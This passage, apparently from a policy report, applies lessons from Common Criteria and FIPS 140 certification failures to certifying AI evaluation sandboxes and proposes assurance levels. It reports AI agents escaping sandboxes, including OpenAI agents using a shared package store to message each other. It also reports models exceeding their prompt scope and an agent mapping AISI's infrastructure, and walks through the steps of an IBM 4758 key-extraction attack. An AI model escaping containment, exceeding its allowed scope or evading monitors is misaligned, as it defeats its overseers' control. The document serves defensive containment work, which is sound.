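Many testers see that trade-off as unavoidable. In atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)*, laboratory manager Ken Hake responds to vendors who want faster and cheaper Common Criteria examinations. He agrees that everyone would like them to be faster, but argues that a lower cost means less work, and therefore less scrutiny and less assurance. Laboratories have a financial interest in this argument because they sell the work, but the interim certificates support it.

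The argument does not apply to time spent waiting. Nobody was examining Amazon's module during most of its 329 days in the queue, so a shorter wait would not have made the review less thorough. Better scheduling can also help without cutting any work. Hake notes that Sweden's certification body agrees on dates for its feedback on each laboratory report, so vendors can plan their replies.

Automation could also save examination time, but only for checks whose right answer is known in advance. A computer could test an evaluation environment's scorer and look for an open internet connection in minutes, before every run. Searching for unknown flaws still takes the examiner's time. Cutting that time would reduce the assurance, as Hake says, unless AI models become good enough at the search to replace some of the human effort.

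## How vendors narrow and steer what is certified

A vendor can also make certification easier by giving the laboratory less to examine or by finding a more lenient laboratory. Many of the documented cases come from Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues who broke some of the products themselves. Their accounts explain well how certified products failed, but because they chose cases that went wrong, the accounts cannot show how common these practices are.

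### Leaving risky functions out

SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition, a USB drive that encrypts files for government agencies and financial institutions, received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL2 in September 2009. The Target of Evaluation was only the drive's circuit board. According to the Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009), the evaluation excluded the computer the drive plugs into, firmware upgrades, and the server software that companies use to manage their drives. The laboratory tested the drive's connection to the server software but not the software itself, which is an obvious target for attackers because it can reset a forgotten password.

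A vendor can also leave a type of protection out of a Security Target. In the late 1990s Iceland set up a national medical database, although most of its doctors objected on privacy grounds. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* reports that the database's Security Targets called for passwords and audit logs but avoided discussing inference controls in detail. These controls stop people from working out private facts by combining harmless-looking queries. The database needed them to prevent abuse, but they are hard to build. A laboratory could confirm that the passwords worked without finding out whether patients' privacy was safe.

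An AI developer could similarly certify its sandbox but leave out the harness's custom tools, even if they can reach the internet.

### Assuming a friendly setting

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had been certified at EAL4, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports that the company promoted the certificate heavily. The certificate followed a standard Protection Profile for operating systems, which was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered casual or accidental attempts to get past the system's security. The profile expressly excluded determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers.

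On this basis, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, advised users in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* not to connect the computer to the internet, not to use email, and not to install software unless they trusted its developer completely. He thought a higher assurance level would only have given more confidence that Windows 2000 met a weak set of requirements.

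Shapiro acknowledged that this was the most complete operating system profile available and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better, so Microsoft had not chosen an unusually weak one. Shapiro, who was developing a rival system, went too far in writing that an EAL4 examination need not look at the software at all, since EAL4 includes source code, at least in the current edition of the standard. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought Shapiro had the general idea right but complained that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security.

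The profile encouraged that mistake because it described the risk it covered as "moderate". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called this a form of grade inflation. People in the Common Criteria community worried that assurance would look impossibly hard, so they slightly exaggerated how effective the levels were.

The equivalent for an evaluation environment would be a Security Target that assumes the model under test will stay within the scope set in its prompt, which several models did not do in 2026.

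### Certifying a configuration nobody uses

Anderson and Fuloria give the example of Windows NT, an earlier Microsoft system. Its certificate covered workstations without disks, which were useful only as terminals that relied on a server. A company that ran Windows NT on ordinary computers was therefore using a configuration the laboratory had not examined. Microsoft seems to have chosen more realistic configurations later. It says in *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* that the examination of both products covered a wide range of real-world features and uses.

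Even a realistic configuration can be hard for customers to reproduce. The Australasian scheme advised buyers to order SanDisk's drives in multiples of 20, because distributors could open the sealed cartons to fill smaller orders. An office that ordered only five drives would lose the evidence that nobody had tampered with them in transit.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that a 1970 US defence report recommended certifying a system's design and separately certifying each installation, including the procedures of the people running it. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify only the design.

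A testing contractor could certify its sandbox with the network switched off, then switch the network on for every customer whose tests need internet access.

### Drawing the boundary around the strong part

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS reported that it could open several encrypted USB drives, including SanDisk's, without the password. The encryption itself was sound. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) explains that a program on the user's computer checked the password and then unlocked the drive by sending it a string of characters, which was always the same. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send this string whatever password the user typed.

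At least three of the affected models had FIPS 140-2 certificates. NIST's *Certificate #932* (2008) covers the SanDisk module at level 2. SanDisk's *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller Security Policy* (2008) drew the module's boundary around a controller chip, a small memory and the connection between them. Kingston (2008) described the same boundary for its own version of the module. The password program was outside this boundary. SanDisk's policy put the chance of randomly guessing a password at less than one in a million, but an attacker who knew the string did not need to guess the password.

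NIST initially blamed the software that authorised decryption, not the certified module. When Route Fifty reported, NIST had not revoked any certificates but was considering whether to change the certification process. Verbatim, another affected vendor, also said that the problem was only in the program on the user's computer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, while Kingston recalled several product lines. Even if the flaw was outside the certified module, confidential files on a lost drive were still exposed. Schneier, in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, observed that buyers assume a certified product is secure.

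Part of the weakness also probably lay inside the boundary. SanDisk's policy lists password authentication among the module's own functions. Three months before SySS's report, the Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program had stated that the drive itself compared the user's password with a stored one. That is hard to reconcile with a program that always sent the same string. The laboratory's test software was made for older hardware, so the laboratory could not test logging in and out through the drive's programming interface.

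The vendors kept the exclusion but improved the design. SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy* (2011) still places the files on the login software's partition outside the boundary. But the newer drive uses the password to derive a key that protects the encryption key, so a fixed string should no longer be enough to unlock it. For a level 3 drive, Kingston excluded the same kind of files but added a digital signature to prevent changes. A signature would not stop an attacker from running an altered copy on another computer, so SanDisk's change probably matters more.

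IBM's 4758, a device that stores banks' cryptographic keys, is a more extreme case. It was the first product to reach FIPS 140 level 4, with layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The certificate did not cover the banking software that ran on the device. That software would release keys only in encrypted form, and it protected the strongest ones with a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves. Murdoch and colleagues describe how an attacker could get around this:

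1. The attacker has the device generate two 56-bit keys, then finds their values by trying every possibility. This took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joins halves of the two keys into a new 112-bit key. The software allows this because it doesn't check which halves belong together.
3. The attacker has the device export its other keys, encrypted with the new key, and decrypts them.

The attacker does not have to touch the mesh or the sensors. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate did not cover the software, and IBM did little to tell them.

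An AI developer could do the same by certifying the container but not the package service behind it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a service, so a certificate covering only the containers could have been accurate even while the agents were escaping.

### Choosing a lenient laboratory or country

Shapiro told GCN in 2007 that vendors were negotiating with laboratories and "walking down the street" to another if the first would not give them what they wanted. Shapiro insisted that this was actually happening, though the article names no vendor. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute said some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

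In the best-documented case, from the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' driving hours, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French side wrote a Protection Profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory examine it. The British government could then oppose the proposals only by challenging a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it chose to let the French have their way. The French government might dispute this account. The promoters of Iceland's medical database also chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise.

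A developer could take its sandbox to an accredited laboratory that had never tried to break out of one, or to a country whose officials had never reviewed such work. International recognition of certificates makes this worthwhile, since a certificate from the least demanding country may count in all the others.

### Advertising an examination as a certificate

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, bought two models of the terminals British shoppers use to enter their card PINs, each for under $20. Visa had approved both. One way to meet its requirements was to show that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal. The researchers tapped the line between card and terminal in the Ingenico i3300 by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole inside a compartment at the back. For the Dione Xtreme, they drilled a small hole and used a needle.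 The unencrypted line carried the PIN and enough card data to make a working copy of the magnetic strip. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's consent.

The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. APACS refused to give the researchers the report or the laboratory's name. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, explained that the terminal was "evaluated" but not "certified". A licensed laboratory had examined it, but no government body had reviewed the work. GCHQ objected only when someone falsely claimed that a product was certified.

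Few people would notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". The official list of certified products was titled "List of evaluated products", and banking experts had told a court that a terminal was certified.

APACS refused to withdraw the terminals, replying that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had compromised very few terminals. Drimer and colleagues knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors alleged thefts of eight-figure sums. They also thought the requirements might have been impossible to meet, because a thin circuit hidden in the card slot could probably read the same data from any cheap terminal, though they had not built one. If they were right, a careful laboratory should have rejected either the terminal or the requirements.

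Vendors can also advertise an examination before it is finished. techpartner.news' *SanDisk eligible for Common Criteria certification* quotes a SanDisk manager publicising the start of testing for the Cruzer drive. The drive was later certified, but a buyer who relied on the headline would have had no guarantee that it would be.

AI developers could easily use either phrase. A developer might state in a safety report that an accredited laboratory had "evaluated" the sandbox. It might also state that certification was under way, even though the tests that justified releasing the model had already finished.

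### Anderson's economic argument

Certification is supposed to help buyers who can't judge quality for themselves. Anderson and Fuloria explain the problem using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, in which half the cars are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000. If buyers can't tell them apart, they might offer $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the market fills with bad cars and the price falls towards $1,000. A trustworthy inspection would let the good cars sell for what they are worth.

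An inspection is less trustworthy if the seller chooses and pays the inspector. Under the Orange Book, the American scheme that preceded Common Criteria, the National Security Agency examined products for the government, which would use them. This often took two or three years, which was one reason for moving to commercial laboratories. Vendors now have a reason to choose the least demanding laboratory, and laboratories have a reason to please the vendors who pay them.

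Buyers may not object, because those following a purchasing rule need only the certificate. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, told GCN, "We're just going through the motions." Richard Smith, a computer scientist who studied 860 product examinations, treats certification as a business decision. According to Jackson's *The Common Criteria*, Smith advises vendors that they probably don't want a higher assurance level than their competitors have, and that the lowest level may be enough for a cheaper product.

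The last part of the argument is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* notes that one party often pays for protection while another carries the risk of failure. Banks approved the payment terminals and shops bought them, but cardholders could lose their money. Drimer and colleagues estimate that British banks saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts by issuing cheaper cards that relied on the terminals to protect the PIN. When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks often accused them of carelessness and cited the certification as evidence.

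Anderson and Fuloria also warn that a certificate can attract the wrong vendors if buying one is cheaper than improving the product. They cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, who found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random sites. A Common Criteria examination costs far more than a website seal, so the effect is probably weaker there.

Vendors do sometimes lose business when their products fail. After criminals tampered with payment terminals at Shell's British fuel stations in 2006, Shell withdrew them, and their maker sold its terminal business. Drimer and colleagues thought this commercial pressure had since weakened, because two companies now appeared to control most of the market.

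A developer probably has more reason to seek a lenient laboratory to examine its scorer than to examine its sandbox. If its model escapes, the developer may suffer damage to its own systems and reputation, as OpenAI did. But a test that understates the model's dangerous capabilities helps the developer, and most of the resulting harm would fall on other people.

### What the schemes did about it

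Fixed Protection Profiles, which NIAP now requires vendors to follow exactly, are the most direct answer to scope-narrowing. *Revision of the NVLAP Common Criteria Testing Laboratory Accreditation Program* announces that NIST revised its accreditation of Common Criteria laboratories and their test methods in 2013 to match the changes in the American scheme. But the outcome under a fixed profile depends largely on who writes it. Windows 2000 already followed a standard profile, and the weakness was in the profile itself. Anderson and Fuloria found the same problem in American standards for high-security locks, which the vendors had in effect written. The standards tested whether a lock resisted picking but not "bumping", a simple technique that opened most of the high-security locks on the market.

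Government review has a mixed record. GCHQ argued that its direct involvement in each certification counters any race to the bottom among laboratories. The Ingenico terminal is not evidence against this, because it never went through that review. SanDisk's drive did go through government review, but SySS opened it within three months. Review can also fail for political reasons, as it did with the tachographs.

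For years, authorities only threatened to remove bad laboratories' licences, and Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case by 2012 in which one had been removed. Authorities may have corrected laboratories in milder ways, but Anderson and Fuloria thought they should occasionally shut one down as a warning to the others. The FIPS programme now has a more concrete system. Since April 2023, it has added up each laboratory's penalty points over two years, and too many can lead to suspension (NIST 2023). Laboratories must also submit at least two test reports a year to show that they are still competent (NIST 2024). It is unclear whether NIST has suspended any laboratory for collecting too many points. Suspending one would have serious drawbacks while the programme is not accepting new laboratories.

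Publishing the documents has worked best, at least for outside experts. Shapiro could criticise the Windows 2000 certificate because anyone could read the profile. The SanDisk drive's Security Target, by Leiwo and Hendrie (2009), defines the login window as software on the user's computer, so a careful reader could have worked out that it was not part of the certified circuit board. Few buyers would have studied a 53-page document that closely, and those who did would also have read that the drive checked the password itself. But the report on the payment terminal was secret, so customers who disputed a withdrawal could not challenge it.

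Drimer and colleagues proposed two further remedies. Certification bodies would register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and take action against anyone who used it without a full certificate. Each certificate for equipment the public has to rely on would also come with a reward for anyone who proved the laboratory wrong by finding a flaw. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. It would suit containment particularly well, because a researcher who sent a message from inside a certified sandbox to an outside server would have clear proof of a flaw.

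## Whether certified products are more secure

A laboratory may miss something even when a vendor submits all the important parts of a product. Laboratories find many ordinary mistakes, which vendors then fix. But laboratories have also missed serious flaws in some of the most thoroughly examined products on the market, in one case for about 14 years.

### What laboratories have found

The best figures come from FIPS 140. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports results described that October by Annabelle Lee, who then ran NIST's validation programme. The programme's laboratories had found flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management in 80 of 164 cryptographic modules (49%). They had also found security flaws in 88 of 332 algorithm implementations (27%) and documentation errors in about two-thirds of those implementations.

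The rate was no better nine years later, when a NIST handout (2011) reported that 61% of modules had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing. NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes that vendors would have sold the modules as they were. Without a laboratory to check their work, some might have tested more carefully or found the flaws themselves. But vendors had considered even the flawed modules ready for outside examination.

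The evidence for Common Criteria is similar but thinner. In 2006 NIAP officials told GAO that examiners found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an examination led to two or three fixes on average. Four vendors confirmed that the process had found flaws in their products or documentation. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited also thought it had improved how they developed software, which could benefit products they never certified. However, instead of fixing a flaw, a vendor could remove the faulty feature from the examination and leave the flaw in the product.

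In *SoK*, Patel (2026) gives examples of typical mistakes, drawing partly on experience as an examiner at an American laboratory. For example, a Security Target may list twelve ways of encrypting a connection when the device offers only nine. A device may also accept an outdated protocol it should reject, or trust a website's digital certificate that the examiner deliberately made invalid. Vendors rarely intend to mislead. They copy claims from an older product's Security Target, or write them from a specification sheet before the final version exists. Laboratories are well placed to catch these mistakes because examiners can watch whether the device does what the requirement specifies.

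### The record of smart cards

Smart cards and similar security chips seem to provide the best evidence that thorough examination works. They store secret keys in bank cards, passports and computers, and laboratories test them by attacking them with specialised equipment. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) checked certified products against the US government's National Vulnerability Database and found only two distinct flaws in certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates.

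The record is probably worse than that, because the smart card industry does not report flaws mainly through this database. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) explains that manufacturers also limit the chips to a few functions, such as storing keys and signing documents, which makes them easier to audit. An evaluation environment has many more functions, so the same auditing effort would probably leave more flaws undiscovered.

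### ROCA and the cost of a secret design

RSA is a common method for encrypting and digitally signing data. It uses pairs of keys, one public and one private, and each pair is made from two very large prime numbers. Finding such primes is slow on a small chip, so the German chipmaker Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime.

Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that the company started using Fast Prime to generate RSA keys around 2010, after thorough reviews. Germany's BSI certified it as part of a software library, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. But the primes had a hidden structure, which made it possible to calculate a private key from the public one. Nemec, Sys and colleagues discovered this flaw in January 2017. *ROCA* (2017), their paper, reports that products certified under FIPS 140-2 and at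 Common Criteria EAL5 or above had contained it since at least 2012. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys. Breaking a key of a commonly used length would have cost at most about $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time.

The algorithm had apparently never been publicly reviewed. Bernstein and Lange, two cryptographers writing on the cr.yp.to blog (2017), thought certification had encouraged this secrecy. Attack potential includes points for knowledge that is hard to obtain, so a secret design can make a product look harder to attack. Here the secrecy gave no protection, because an attacker needed only the public key.

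Nemec and colleagues did not need the design either. They generated large numbers of keys on smart cards and studied the keys' statistical properties. A laboratory could have collected the same keys and might have noticed the pattern, but it would still have had to work out that the pattern was dangerous. According to Infineon, the mathematical methods that showed the danger were newly developed.

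The flaw was also hard to trace. Estonia's identity cards used the faulty library, but a memo sent to EU governments in June 2017 named only two other products. Janovsky and colleagues report that the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. Their software linked the flaw to 16 certificates and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

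Many certified products share parts in this way. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified just a dozen certified components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely. If AI testers relied on one certified framework, a flaw the examiner missed would affect all of them.

### EUCLEAK and about 80 examinations

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab reported a different flaw in Infineon's library, which affected ECDSA, another digital signature method. One step of the calculation took slightly longer for some secret values than for others, so an attacker who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes could work out the key. Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and library went through about 80 high-level Common Criteria examinations. One chip family received seven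 certificates between 2015 and 2024.

The laboratories had suitable equipment, since measuring a chip's emissions is a standard part of such examinations. Roche believes nobody had previously shown that this version of the calculation could leak secrets, though researchers had successfully attacked a closely related one. Infineon had also added a countermeasure to this step, which may have persuaded examiners that the step was safe.

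The number of examinations is less impressive than it sounds. If each had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of the 80 found it would have been 98%. Either the chance was much lower than 5% or the examinations were not independent. Lack of independence is probably at least part of the explanation because, as Janovsky and colleagues note, the same laboratory usually carries out a product's first examination and its later ones. Evaluation environments that need frequent renewals might benefit from changing laboratories occasionally.

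To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. NinjaLab advises that logging in with an affected YubiKey, a popular security device, is still safer than not using such a device. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software and was still analysing other products.

### Flaws between components, in manufacturing and in the standard

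Some flaws arise when one certified product uses another incorrectly. In 2019 researchers published Minerva, a group of timing flaws, one of which affected the Athena IDProtect smart card. The card was certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. It used a certified library that offered secure and fast versions of the same functions, and the library's public Security Target included a warning that the fast versions lacked certain protections. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card probably used the fast versions by mistake. Apparently nobody examining the card acted on the warning.

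Manufacturing can also introduce a flaw. According to SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, Taiwan issued citizens smart cards whose chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with additions. The card itself had a FIPS 140-2 certificate at level 2. In 2013 researchers worked out the private keys of some cards, and Nemec and colleagues attribute this to a manufacturing defect in the random number generator. Even when a design is good, a laboratory that examines a few samples cannot guarantee that every copy will work.

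In the case of Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006, the standard itself was flawed. The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, researchers at Microsoft, showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. A laboratory could pass a module that used Dual EC, because the module followed the standard correctly. NIST advised against using it only in September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness.

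Validated modules could therefore include a suspect generator for six years after a public warning. More laboratory testing would not have helped, because the laboratories were testing against the wrong requirement. The National Security Agency also runs NIAP, so the case is a reason to be cautious about letting an organisation with an interest in breaking into products set the requirements for protecting them.

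### What the sec-certs data show

Janovsky and colleagues used data on 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and the rest archived, to test whether products examined more thoroughly have fewer flaws. Individual cases cannot show this. Their software downloaded the public documents, extracted details such as the assurance level, and matched each product's maker, name and version with entries in the vulnerability database. Two researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of them correct.

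The software found 3,114 vulnerabilities affecting 362 certified products. Most (59%) became public after certification, so a laboratory could not have found them in public sources beforehand. The other 41% were already public, though some products may have contained fixes that did not appear in the data. At least one vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued.

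The researchers then left out smart cards and calculated how strongly a product's grades correlated with the number and average severity of vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid. A correlation of −1 would mean higher grades always went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Grade | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
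|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The overall assurance level had no statistically significant relationship with the number of vulnerabilities, but products with higher levels tended to have less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but correlations of about −0.3 leave most of the variation unexplained. They could also arise because the kinds of product that vendors certify at high levels tend to have milder flaws anyway. Still, if thorough examination does prevent the worst flaws, it would matter a great deal for a sandbox, where one severe flaw can be enough for a model to escape.

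Better flaw handling, by contrast, is associated with slightly more known vulnerabilities, probably because vendors with a good process for handling reports also publish more of their flaws. If so, the number of known vulnerabilities partly measures how open a vendor is.

The data have other gaps. Only 13% of certificates matched any product in the database, and the researchers regard their count as a lower bound. They also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the certified scope. Most importantly, they did not compare certified products with uncertified ones, so their results offer some evidence about the value of a higher level but very little about the value of having a certificate.

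### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Comparing certified products with uncertified ones would be difficult because vendors choose whether to seek a certificate. Those that do probably have more government customers and larger security teams, so their products might have been more secure than average anyway. Jackson reports that, in Richard Smith's study of product examinations, 49% of the vendors taking part since 2002 appeared to have dropped out, even after allowing for mergers and business failures. If the vendors that stayed were those with more secure products, certification would also look more effective than it is.

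Differences in scrutiny have the opposite effect, since more known flaws can simply mean that more people looked. Patel notes that certified products attract attackers far more capable than many laboratories assume. Researchers also have more reason to attack a chip that people consider unbreakable, and certification documents can help them do it. When NinjaLab studied the chip in Google's Titan security key, it used German and Dutch certification reports to find related smart cards that were easier to experiment on.

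NIST's counts avoid some of these problems because they describe the same module before and after testing. But they include only the flaws that laboratories found. A laboratory that found two flaws would report the same number whether the module had two or twenty.

Smith, who had worked on product examinations, believed that certification made products more secure but had never been able to guarantee the absence of flaws. He described the system as not good but "better than nothing". That seems about right, though the evidence for how much more secure certified products are is weak.

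### The missing measures of effectiveness

GAO found in 2006 that NIAP had never measured how effective its examinations were. Laboratories had information about flaws and fixes, but NIAP had not collected it because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. GAO suggested that NIAP consider publishing totals, which need not reveal any vendor's secrets.

GAO also surveyed government agencies, and 15 of the 18 that had bought certified products reported benefits. They mentioned help with purchasing decisions (11 agencies), good documentation (9) and greater standardisation (1). None of these benefits shows that the products were harder to attack.

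The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendation and said NIAP was already collecting figures through monthly reports and preparing a form for laboratories to record every improvement made during an examination. The department's stated goal was to demonstrate that examinations provide value, which is a poor starting point for finding out whether they do. It is unclear whether NIAP ever published the results.

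The figures NIST collected from laboratories every quarter come closest to an official measure. They cover the period before certification, while sec-certs, a project run by university researchers, covers the period after it. Neither source measures what share of a product's flaws a laboratory catches.

A scheme could estimate that share by giving the same product to two laboratories. Suppose each finds 20 flaws, and 10 of them are the same. If they worked independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, the product would have about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 flaws, and 10 would remain undiscovered. But both laboratories would tend to find the easy ones, so the true total would probably be higher. The scheme could also plant known faults and count how many the laboratory finds. This would be simple for an evaluation environment, since someone could open a network connection or break a scorer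 before the examination and undo the change afterwards.

### What an examination is likely to catch

Patel's account helps explain why laboratories find some flaws and not others. A Protection Profile cannot include instructions for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search for weaknesses depends on the examiner's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Examiners can miss even a known flaw if the vendor has not disclosed which software components the product contains. Patel thinks that if the vendor lists the components honestly, the search reliably catches known flaws and attacks that require few resources.

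Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and had less direct experience with vulnerability analysis than with other kinds of testing. But ROCA and EUCLEAK support the same conclusion, even for examinations much deeper than those Patel describes.

Examiners also tend to test requirements one at a time, so they can miss problems that come from combining features. At OpenAI, an examiner could have confirmed that each container was separate and that the shared credential gave access only to the package store. Both could have been true while agents used the store to exchange messages.

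Safeguards that should respond to failures are also harder to test, because the examiner has to cause the failure. Some products offer no way to do this, so the laboratory tests a modified version. An evaluation environment should therefore let examiners stage an escape attempt and check whether the monitoring raises an alarm and someone stops the run.

Examiners of an evaluation environment would probably find an open internet connection, excessive permissions, an outdated component with a published flaw, or a scorer that accepts an empty answer, if the requirements covered them. They would be much less likely to find an unknown flaw like the ones OpenAI's agents used. Certification could reasonably replace some of a tester's own checks for known mistakes, but a developer would still need to monitor a certified sandbox and be ready for a model to escape from it.

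## What assurance levels for an evaluation environment would have to say

No established scheme grades evaluation environments, but several organisations have published scales or guidance that cover some of what one would need. Common Criteria could supply a format for the requirements and a way to score attacks. The attacker is the hardest part to describe, because each level should specify how strong an attacker the environment can contain, and here the attacker is the model under test, whose strength the test is meant to measure.

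### Existing scales and guidance

AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its toolkit in August 2025. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- tooling: which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code
- host: whether it can escape to the computer underneath or damage it
- network: what it can contact, including the internet

Keeping the axes separate makes sense, because in AISI's July incident the virtual machines held but the internet connection was open. AISI offers the protocol as a basis for the person responsible for the risk and the technical lead to decide each case together. The axes describe the isolation, not how thoroughly anyone has checked it. None specifically covers credentials, messages between runs or how quickly staff respond, all of which mattered at OpenAI.

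*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian guidance of 12 November 2026, covers more of these points. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, to use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, to test the emergency shutdown, and to learn from incidents. It does not set grades for these actions, so an organisation that tests its shutdown once a year and one that tests it before every run could both say they follow the guidance.

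The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency behind the guidance, had added more specific controls to its general security manual in August. Under these controls, applications should use short-lived credentials rather than permanent ones, and no two applications should share a credential. OpenAI's shared package credential broke the second rule.

Singh and colleagues compare sandboxes on fifteen dimensions, including containment, observability, reproducibility and network realism. Their threat model covers attacks on the test apparatus and its evidence, which matters if a model might tamper with its own log. But they designed their framework mainly for robots and other systems with physical effects, and they meant it for working out which claims a body of evidence supports. It doesn't define ranked assurance levels that a regulator could require.

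*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, does set out such a ladder. It has five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. Each level corresponds to an attacker, from amateurs at level 1, through criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. RAND describes the weakest attacker as roughly one person with several days and $1,000, and the strongest as about 1,000 people with years and $1 billion.

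Defining a level by the attacker it must stop makes the level easy to interpret. But RAND's attackers are people trying to get in, while an evaluation environment has to stop a model from getting out. Headcount and budget are poor measures of a model as an attacker, because the tester pays to run it and making another copy takes only computing power.

Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations, probably has the closest thing to a working scheme. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container that shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, and the task's author decides what the sandbox can reach. At "strict", a barrier separates the sandbox from that kernel, programs cannot gain extra privileges, and the person launching the tests decides what the sandbox can reach. If Hawk cannot apply one of the strict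 controls, it does not start the run. A rule like that might have helped at Irregular, where nobody had intended to leave internet access on.

Even in a "strict" run, an operator can allow access to the whole internet or to a graphics processor, and allowing a graphics processor removes the barrier around that part of the sandbox. Web-search tools that run on the model provider's servers also bypass the sandbox's network rules unless the operator turns on a separate restriction. METR documents these exceptions clearly, but a buyer who saw only the word "strict" on a certificate would not know about them. A certificate therefore needs to include the configuration that its assurance level applies to.

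### An illustrative Security Target

The Security Target below is an illustration that nobody has adopted, and a real one would be much longer. It covers an offline hacking test like MOTP, in which the model needs some software packages but not the internet. The Target of Evaluation includes the sandboxes, the private network that connects them to the target server, the package store, the log store and the stop controls. It also includes the harness's tools, because AISI's Inspect runs them in its main process and sends only some of their work into the sandbox. The scorer would need a separate document, since its faults affect measurement rather than containment.

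| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| **Assets** | People, systems and data outside the test; the operator's other systems, including model weights; credentials; hidden answers; the log; information about the operator and its staff |
| **Attacker** | The model under test, without its safeguards, in up to 1,000 copies at once. Each copy has full control of its own sandbox for up to 48 hours. Copies may cooperate, and may use anything that earlier runs left behind |
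| **Assumptions** | Authorised staff do not help the model. The computer hardware works as documented. Someone with the authority to stop a run is on duty throughout |

The list of assumptions is short on purpose. It leaves out two that proved false in 2026: that the network is closed and that the model will stay within the scope of its prompt. The environment has to enforce both conditions.

Information about the operator is on the list of assets because of an experiment at AISI. Staff blocked an agent called OpenClaw from outside networks, except through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI, inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. Some of this came from domain names and security certificates that mentioned AISI. Such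 details could help a model plan an attack and could also reveal that it is in a test.

| Requirement | Illustrative text | How an examiner could check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | The model's code never runs directly on the kernel of a computer that other runs use | Inspect the running system, then attack the barrier |
| **Outbound traffic** | The environment blocks all outside connections, including those of shared services | Try to connect from every component, not just the sandbox |
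| **Credentials** | Each run gets its own credentials, which stop working when it ends. None of them gives access to the model provider or the log store | Try to use one run's credentials in another run, and again after the run ends |
| **Separation between runs** | Nothing one run writes is readable by another | Leave a marker everywhere a run can write, and search for it from a second run |
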